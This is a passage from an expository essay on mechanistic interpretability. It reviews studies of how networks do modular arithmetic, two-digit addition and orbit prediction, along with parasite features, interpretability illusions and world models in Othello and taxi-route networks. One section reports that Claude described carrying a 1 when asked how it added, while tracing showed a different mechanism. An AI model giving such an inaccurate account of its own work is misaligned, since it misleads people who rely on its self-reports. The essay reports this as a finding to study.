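In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) thought both accounts described single neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. They noticed that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, just as the shuffles rearrange the cups. The main matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's five values, like those in the table above, measure how far each vector extends in some direction. In Wu and colleagues' account, all the neurons in a group must use the same direction, and there must be neurons for every pair of vectors.

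If that is right, the score of a candidate depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, so one question can stand for all 14,400. Wu and colleagues used this to turn the explanation into a proof of accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead of every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
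4. Count the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

For example, if the right answer scores 10 points above any other in the idealised network, and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network also gets the question right. Running a network on every question also proves its accuracy, but requires no explanation of how it works. A good explanation should give nearly the same guarantee with less computation.

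Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-cup task and tried three methods of proof.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported here |
| Vector explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the vector explanation combines very different results. The explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the cases where it failed and found that many of those networks did depart from the explanation. In some, neurons that should have used the same direction did not, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neurons.

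A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. The explanation doesn't specify which values the neurons use or how strongly they affect each score, so the proof has to assume the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. They also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation, because it didn't specify how the neurons multiply.

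A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what makes the network accurate, but interventions can appear to support an explanation that is wrong. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, the results still pointed towards that explanation. Requiring the proof to take less work than checking every question also guards against maps that fit anything. The map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, for example, needs a separate table entry for every question, so it would save no work. But a proof doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since two idealised networks might both be close enough to the real one.

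### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work the same way, without first specifying how either one works. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so their test uses a sample. It takes a network A and makes a variant of it by altering parts that have no effect on how it does the task. It then compares hidden states, using a measure of how well a linear map can turn one network's states into another's. If A and another network, B, work in the same way, A's variant should be no more similar to A than B is. The test does the same with A and B exchanged, and repeats both comparisons n times. If s is the number of times the variant is the closer match, the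 score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Two networks that the test cannot distinguish score about 1, because the variant wins half of the 2n comparisons. If the variant wins every comparison, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

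Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they aren't sure why.

It is hard to say from the score of 0.43 whether the different sorting algorithms are equivalent. The algorithms are the same if the description is "sorts the list and checks it", and different if it includes how they sort. Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence depends on a chosen level of detail, and argue that a definition without one does not work. All networks with the same outputs are equivalent if the description covers only outputs, but a network is equivalent only to an exact copy of itself if the description includes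 every weight.

### The same at which level?

The question of whether a Clock network and a Pizza network have the same mechanism also has several answers.

| Description of the network | Do Clock and Pizza networks share it? |
|---|---|
| It adds numbers modulo 59 | Yes |
| It combines approximate clues from several circles | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| It adds angles, or it takes midpoints | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree |
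| It uses certain frequencies | Not necessarily, and two Clock networks may differ too |

Chughtai and colleagues found a similar pattern with permutations. They interpreted all their networks as using one general method, though networks trained from different random starting weights used different matrices. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge in modular addition to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which favourable starting values give some features an advantage.

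Only the third row of the table contains a real disagreement about how the networks work. The networks could share a template, as McCracken and colleagues claim, and still combine the inputs differently, as Zhong and colleagues claim. Anyone who says that two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore has to say at which level, and evidence that they match at one level may not show that they match at another.

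The level of description also determines what we can predict. We can use the shared template to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need if we increase the modulus. To predict which sums will fail when we remove all but one circle, we need to know whether the network takes midpoints. To choose which circle to remove, we need the network's particular frequencies, which we can learn only by examining that network.

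## Language models that add two-digit numbers: is there a carry?

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right without writing out any working. It could be using column addition, the school method, which carries a 1 to the tens when the units add up to 10 or more, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it is.

The score rules out guessing but not much else. A stored table of answers for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would need only 10,000 entries, far fewer than Block's table of conversations. There is also reason to doubt that Llama uses the school method, which works on separate digits. A language model reads text in units called *tokens*, and Llama has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives 27 as one symbol rather than as a 2 and a 7. Networks can learn to work digit by digit in other circumstances.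 In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition and found that it handled the digits in parallel, with different algorithms for different positions.

Researchers have proposed at least three other accounts of how general language models add.

### An estimate and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for them with 30 million *features*, which are easier to label because each is active on few inputs. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by altering some features in the real model.

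Researchers found two main routes to the answer when a language model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

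Neither route needs a carry. In the school method, we have to know that 6 + 9 is more than 9 before we can work out the tens digit. The model gets the tens digit from the estimate, which can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer.

The "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for instance, the model has to predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as we would expect if the model computes it separately.

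This is good evidence that the two routes exist, but weaker evidence that they are the only ones. The researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. The substitute features also reproduce the model imperfectly, and people decide how to label and group them.

### What Claude says it did

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

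Unlike Quine's native speakers, who follow rules they can't state, Claude stated a rule that it didn't seem to have followed. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this mismatch arose because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

Claude's description of its method is very weak evidence for a carry. If a model has learned to describe sums as people do, we would expect it to describe the school method whatever its mechanism. Claude had also given its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the answer can't have depended on the explanation. A model that writes out the columns before answering is different, because it can read the carry back from its own text.

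### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They concluded that all three represent a number as a kind of *helix*, which combines a position along a line with positions on four circles. The circles repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the models would add their angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, two of the circles give:

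| | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| Angle of 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Sum of the angles | 540°, the same as 180° | 342° |
| Position | ends in 5 | ends in 95 |

The line can separate 95 from 195, which have the same position on both circles. As in modular addition, one circle isn't enough, because consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100. They are 36° apart on the circle of 10, so the last digit is much less prone to error. This method again combines a rough size with an exact last digit, without using a carry.

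The evidence that GPT-J stores numbers as points on a helix is strong. The researchers fitted a helix to the model's hidden states for the first number in a sum. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the helix point for the original number. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied the whole original state and 3.1 when they used a polynomial curve instead of a helix. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that a helix is not so flexible that it can fit any data.

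There is less evidence for the rotation itself. In GPT-J, a helix for the sum appears in layers 14 to 18, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. If a network represents all numbers as helices and works out the sum, we would expect to find a helix for the sum whether it adds angles, takes midpoints or looks up the answer. In Llama, the helix for the sum had less effect on the output than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method.

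GPT-J's mistakes show that errors can be a misleading guide to mechanism. The model gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, and 46% of its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low, like those of a child who forgets to carry and adds 27 and 64 to get 81. Forgotten carries would be concentrated in sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference between those sums and the rest. Another 28% of the wrong answers are 10 too high, which forgetting to carry can't explain. The researchers suspect a fault in the last stage, because the model's scores for the possible answers tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores.

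### A bag of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give the third account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising every sum or following a single procedure. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers.

The researchers looked for the neurons that mattered most to each of the four basic operations. In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Plotting a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers often showed a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little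 to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. About 91% of the important neurons matched at least one type of rule.

To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

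The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and counted a neuron as matching a rule if their patterns overlapped by more than 60%. So the 91% figure shows only that simple rules roughly describe most of these neurons. The researchers also note that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

### How far the accounts conflict

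| | Estimate and last digit | Helix | Small rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| What the researchers examined | features of a substitute network | mainly hidden states | mainly single neurons |
| How the model adds | combines a rough size with an exact last digit | adds angles | adds up support from many rules |

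Claude may work differently from the other models, so the account of how it adds can't directly contradict the other accounts. But the helix and small-rules accounts both come from studies of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models doesn't reconcile them.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same parts. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 as a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle of 10. The second team modelled the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons as reading from helices, and the modelled values preserved about 75% of the performance the real values gave.

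Researchers still disagree about whether the model first computes the sum and then reads off the answer, or whether many separate rules each make the answer more likely without the sum ever being computed. The two stages in GPT-J's layers favour the first view for that model. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives similar evidence for Llama 3.1 8B, describing an "addition module" that the model uses for several tasks. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. We would not expect this reuse if the model's rules applied only to written sums.

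None of the three accounts relies on a carry, but none of the teams set out to show that there isn't one.

### Searching Llama for a carry

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the carry. They tested the school method of addition as the algorithm, with a variable that records whether there is a carry.

Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11. Only the base produces a carry, so if we replace its carry value with the source's, the algorithm outputs 81 instead of 91.

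Searches limited to rotations had found no part of Llama's hidden state that gives the same result when swapped. Sutter and colleagues then allowed a slightly freer linear map, which rotates the hidden state and can then stretch and skew two of the resulting coordinates before one of them is swapped. With this map, they found a coordinate that controlled the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, including on sums not used in the search.

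The researchers argue that Llama doesn't use this coordinate as a carry, even though it counts as one by the usual standard of interchange interventions. They argue that the map created the connection between the coordinate and the answer, and they call such a false match a *parasite feature*.

### Making a false carry

A toy network with two numbers in its hidden state, d and s, shows how this can happen.

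- d is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't. Nothing later in the network uses d.
- s is 0 for every ordinary sum. If someone pushes it below −1, the network's answer comes out 10 too low, and if they push it above 1, the answer comes out 10 too high.

In Sutter and colleagues' terms, d is a *discriminative direction* because it separates two kinds of input, and s is a *steering direction* because changing it changes the output. The network never uses one to set the other.

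We describe the hidden state with two new coordinates, u = d and v = s − d. This map is linear and reversible, since d = u and s = u + v. We then swap u and leave v unchanged.

| | d | s | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 91 |
| Source: 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 29 |
| Base with u from the source | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 81 |

The answer is 81, as the algorithm requires. A swap in the other direction gives 39, which is what the algorithm gives for 18 + 11 with a carry. The coordinate u would pass every such test, but it affects the answer only because we defined v as s − d, so s has to change when u changes and v stays fixed.

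A rotation can't do this here. If we turn the axes by an angle θ and swap one coordinate, s changes by |sin 2θ|, which is never more than 1, so s never passes the threshold. The freer map works because it can read a value along one direction and write the change along another.

The false carry is partly true, since the direction d does record which sums need a carry. But the last digits of the two numbers determine whether their sum needs a carry, so a network that keeps track of those digits may well have such a direction, whatever method it uses to add.

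### The conditions of the theorem

Real hidden states vary more than this, so Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem about when a linear map can produce a parasite feature. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction that do not lie along the same line, and the two groups of inputs must be far enough apart relative to the spread within each group.

The last condition is easiest to see when the directions are perpendicular. Let λ be the amount by which the map moves the state along s for each unit of difference in d. A swap between groups must move the state past the steering threshold, and a swap within a group must not. This requires

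2kλ > m + t and wλ < g.

Here k is the distance of each group from zero along d, and w is the largest spread within a group. The steering threshold is t, the largest value of s on ordinary inputs is m, and g is the smallest gap between an ordinary state and a threshold, with m and g both ignoring the sign of s. A suitable λ exists if

g / w > (m + t) / (2k).

Suppose d varies between 0.9 and 1.1 in one group and between −1.1 and −0.9 in the other, and s varies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then k = 0.9, w = 0.2, m = 0.1, t = 1 and g = 0.9, so the conditions hold for a wide range of λ, from about 0.61 to 4.5. None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions.

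A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the groups must be further apart to begin with. In the toy network, a 45° rotation would be enough if d were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. Limiting a search to rotations therefore makes parasite features less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### When gender seems to control the verb

To show that real models contain such directions, Sutter and colleagues invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs ("the man next to the counter is") and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman next to the counter are"). They then searched Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary agreement well, for a variable that works this way.

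With the freer map, swapping a single coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man made a plural verb more likely, even in sentences held out for testing. A model needs information about gender to choose between "he" and "she" and some way to choose between "is" and "are", and the map had connected the two. Rotations alone had a weaker effect in this model, but in GPT-2 Medium their effect was about as strong as the freer map's.

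In another test, the researchers made the topic of a review control how Llama judged its tone. While Llama judged sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", they replaced a coordinate with the one from the same sentence about a breakfast. The adjectives stayed the same, but on average these swaps multiplied the odds of the researchers' chosen label over the other label by 37.

Nobody would propose these rules as real mechanisms, so the false matches do no harm. The carry is harder to dismiss because carrying does add 10 to a sum. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define what makes two directions causally unrelated, so they needed further evidence that Llama's carry was a parasite.

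First, they moved sums to different points in the plane of the two adjusted coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In real subject-verb agreement, which they used for comparison, plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, but Llama's sums lay in the region where the answer doesn't change.

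Second, they tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry add or subtract other amounts. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. With an amount of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No method of addition carries a 3, so the success with 10 is much less impressive than it first seemed.

Testing on new names had exposed the false match with an untrained Pythia model, but testing on new sums could not expose a false match here. A direction that separates sums by their last digits will work just as well on sums the search did not use, and so will a direction that changes any answer by a fixed amount.

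### The dispute over illusions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a similar problem. It considers swaps along a single direction halfway between two others. One is *disconnected*, meaning that its value differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but its value is the same on both inputs.

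The two hidden states might be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the disconnected value first and the dormant value second. Copying the part along the diagonal from the first state into the second changes the second state to (0, 1). The dormant value was 0 on both inputs but is now 1, and the output may change as if we had transferred a real variable.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model that was choosing the right name in a sentence. It seemed to store the names' positions, but according to earlier work, its layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion and argued that such illusions should be common. They did not reject such swaps altogether, and gave an example from another part of the model where further experiments supported the match.

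In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers intuitive explanations that we would want to keep. A network may store a variable along a direction that partly overlaps with one that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the variable is fake. Wu and colleagues also thought that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps.

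The first objection doesn't apply to parasite features, because later layers may use the discriminative direction. Pythia can use gender to choose pronouns, and the direction that controls the verb's number may be active in other sentences. The match is false because the model doesn't use gender to choose the *number* of the verb. This argument is convincing for gender, where we know the rules of English, but less convincing when we don't know in advance which variables a network should connect.

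Makelov and colleagues also suggested that illusions are less likely in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features there, though mostly with a map less constrained than a rotation.

### Removing the carry

The third piece of evidence about Llama's carry comes from a *removal test*. A swap shows that a state can control the answer, but not that the model needs it. Sutter and colleagues therefore deleted the two coordinates from the hidden state and let the model continue.

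| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two coordinates with the supposed carry | 98.8% |
| Two random coordinates, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

If Llama had lost a carry it needed, the damage should have been much greater. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that used the school method but never carried would get about 45% of sums wrong. By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from GPT-J's hidden states did about as much damage as removing the hidden states entirely.

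The small loss is strong but not conclusive evidence against this particular carry. Other studies have found that when researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts that normally do little can compensate. Llama might have used the two coordinates on ordinary sums and switched to a backup only when they were removed. Sutter and colleagues also accept that the model may store a real carry non-linearly, which their search would have missed.

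A large drop in accuracy would not have proved that the coordinates held a carry either. The neurons that Yavuz found for questions about capital cities were necessary for good answers, but seemed to store nothing about any particular capital. If removing two coordinates ruined Llama's addition, we would still need to know which sums it got wrong. Losing a carry should damage only the sums that need one or, if the model now always carries, only the sums that don't. Losing something more general should damage both kinds.

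## Predicting planetary orbits: does the network use Newton's laws?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse, and his geometry predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation. It gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

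where G is a constant. A neural network that predicts orbits well could be fitting ellipses, calculating forces or doing neither. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained such a network and looked for signs of Newton's law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so that a transformer could learn to predict the next position as a language model learns to predict the next word. On new solar systems, the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planets stood still. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

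This accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses Kepler's method or Newton's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network that only continued each ellipse at the right speed would have been just as accurate.

### Teaching the network something new

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network learns new tasks. Anything that learns from a few examples has to guess the remaining cases, and the kind of pattern it tends to guess is its *inductive bias*. For example, a physicist who knows Newton's laws would extend a few measurements in a way that fits those laws. The test resembles Geiger and colleagues' proposal to judge alignment maps by how well they predict new cases, but it needs no alignment map.

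The test, an *inductive bias probe*, has four steps:

1. Propose a *world model*, which here means a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to each input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. *Fine-tune* a copy of the network on each task, which means training it further on the new examples.
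4. Check whether the copies give similar answers to new inputs with similar states, and different answers to inputs with different states.

With 100 tasks of 100 examples each, the orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network's predictions were still poor. For comparison, they tested a simple method that was given the true state and estimated each force from the two most similar points with known forces. This method predicted the forces well.

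Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Predictions | Formula found (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Comparison method, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
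| Network, third sample | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

These formulas all came from the same fine-tuned network. Their variation mainly suggests that no short formula describes the network's predictions, so it would be a mistake to read the formulas as laws that the network uses.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not have learned that mass from the orbit, whereas the comparison method received it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the search still gave a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ. This result and the test on our solar system, where the masses did not matter, are good evidence that the network did not readily extend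 what it had learned about orbits to forces.

Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better in a small test. Each was given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, even though such models learn from a great deal of text about physics.

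### Ellipses or forces?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. Neighbouring bins have unrelated tokens at the start of training, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space in Vafa and colleagues' trained network. The best linear readout from the tokens explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network with such a map would have difficulty working out the distances that Newton's law depends on.

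Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, in a simpler setting with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They added noise to the earlier positions during training to make the networks robust to their own small errors. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use. The table gives the share of variation explained by a linear readout from the hidden states.

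| | 100 positions | 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 99.8% | about 90% |
| Force | about 90% | 99.9% |
| Long-range predictions | more accurate | less accurate |

They call the network given 100 positions Keplerian and the one given two positions Newtonian. Two recent positions are roughly enough for Newton's method, because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the location determines the force. Fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, works better with a longer record. If these labels are right, the better predictor is the network that doesn't use forces.

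The label "Newtonian" needs more support, though. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that encodes the two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one contains almost everything needed to work out the acceleration, and so the force, even if it never calculated the force itself. A linear readout therefore can't show whether the network calculated the force before predicting the next position. A better test would be to overwrite the supposed representation of the force and check whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

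### Othello boards and legal moves

Other evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Researchers could read the position of the discs from its hidden states. When they altered the stored position, its choice of moves changed as if the board had changed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

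Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with their own Othello networks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled lists of moves. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those lists the same label. The trained transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

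Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together different boards that have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. They also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, and even the wrong reconstructions often allowed the right set of moves.

The two findings are compatible. A network may store the whole board and still rely on the legal moves when it has only 100 examples of a new task, because its original training rewarded it for predicting legal moves. Vafa and colleagues' results give some support to this. When they fine-tuned the transformer to predict whether there were more black or white discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without earlier Othello training. The legal moves alone are not enough to count the discs, so the transformer had probably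 learned more about the board from its earlier training than which moves were legal.

### A good map and illegal turns

A network may also fail a behavioural test even though it contains the model the test was meant to detect. In 2024, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* proposed stricter tests of whether a network's outputs fit a single coherent world. One of the networks was trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. It chose legal turns 99% of the time, but a street map reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the network was far from recovering the true map.

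In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a detailed map in the network's hidden states. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the hidden state at least 90% of the time. They then altered the hidden state to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from there. When they altered the state with random intersections instead, this happened only 8% of the time.

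The illegal turns mostly came from errors in tracking the taxi's location. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long routes the pattern for the current intersection can become too weak to stand out from the others. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after each move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

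Intersections with the same legal turns also had similar patterns. Vafa and colleagues found this kind of grouping in Othello, but here it exists alongside a map of individual intersections. The grouping even helps, because confusing two intersections causes no immediate error if the same turns are legal at both.

The map was worse in taxi networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13–17% of intersections as reliably. A poor result in a behavioural test can therefore mean either that the network lacks a good map or that the test doesn't bring out the one it has. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that anyone who denies that a network has a robust world model should look inside it, or explain why the behavioural test brings out everything it can do. For the orbit network, there is at least some internal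 evidence, since Liu and colleagues found that its map of space was poor.

### When success does imply a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that broad enough success does require information about the environment. Their theorem is about *agents*, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. In the environments they consider, each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. They define a world model as a good estimate of these probabilities.

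The theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions;
- the agent can see the current state and always makes the same choice in the same situation, given the same goal;
- the goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences;
- for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

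The number n is the *depth* of the goals. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, so δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. So reducing the maximum error tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as deep. The bound is tighter for agents very close to optimal.

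### Reading probabilities from choices

The procedure for recovering a probability works like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 whenever a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or push it ten times and have it open more than r times. Each option starts with a different action, so the robot has to choose one before it knows what the door will do.

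| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most r |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most r |

An optimal robot switches to "at most r" when r reaches 3. We can conclude from this alone that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the range. A less capable robot's switch would give us a less precise estimate, because a robot that had to achieve only half the best success rate could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

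The proof requires an agent to succeed on only a small set of these either-or goals. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered probabilities that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

However, Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

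Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem of 1970 is a precursor to this theorem. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves much less than people usually think. In their reading, it shows that under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, in which case the regulator would hardly be a model of its environment.

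### What the agent's choices leave open

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, determines a model of the environment. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show where or in what form the agent stores this information, or whether the agent calculates with it. An agent that used an enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, much as Block's machine could hold a conversation. We could work out the environment's probabilities from the table's entries, although the agent would never use those probabilities to plan.

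A flexible alignment map can learn part of the task itself, as did the one that matched an untrained language model to an algorithm. The procedure avoids this problem. It is the same for every agent and receives only the agent's choices, so it can't learn the environment's probabilities from anywhere else.

The orbit network is not a counterexample to the theorem. It has no actions or goals, and it was trained only to predict one kind of sequence. Predicting those sequences accurately is a much weaker achievement than reaching a wide range of goals many steps away.

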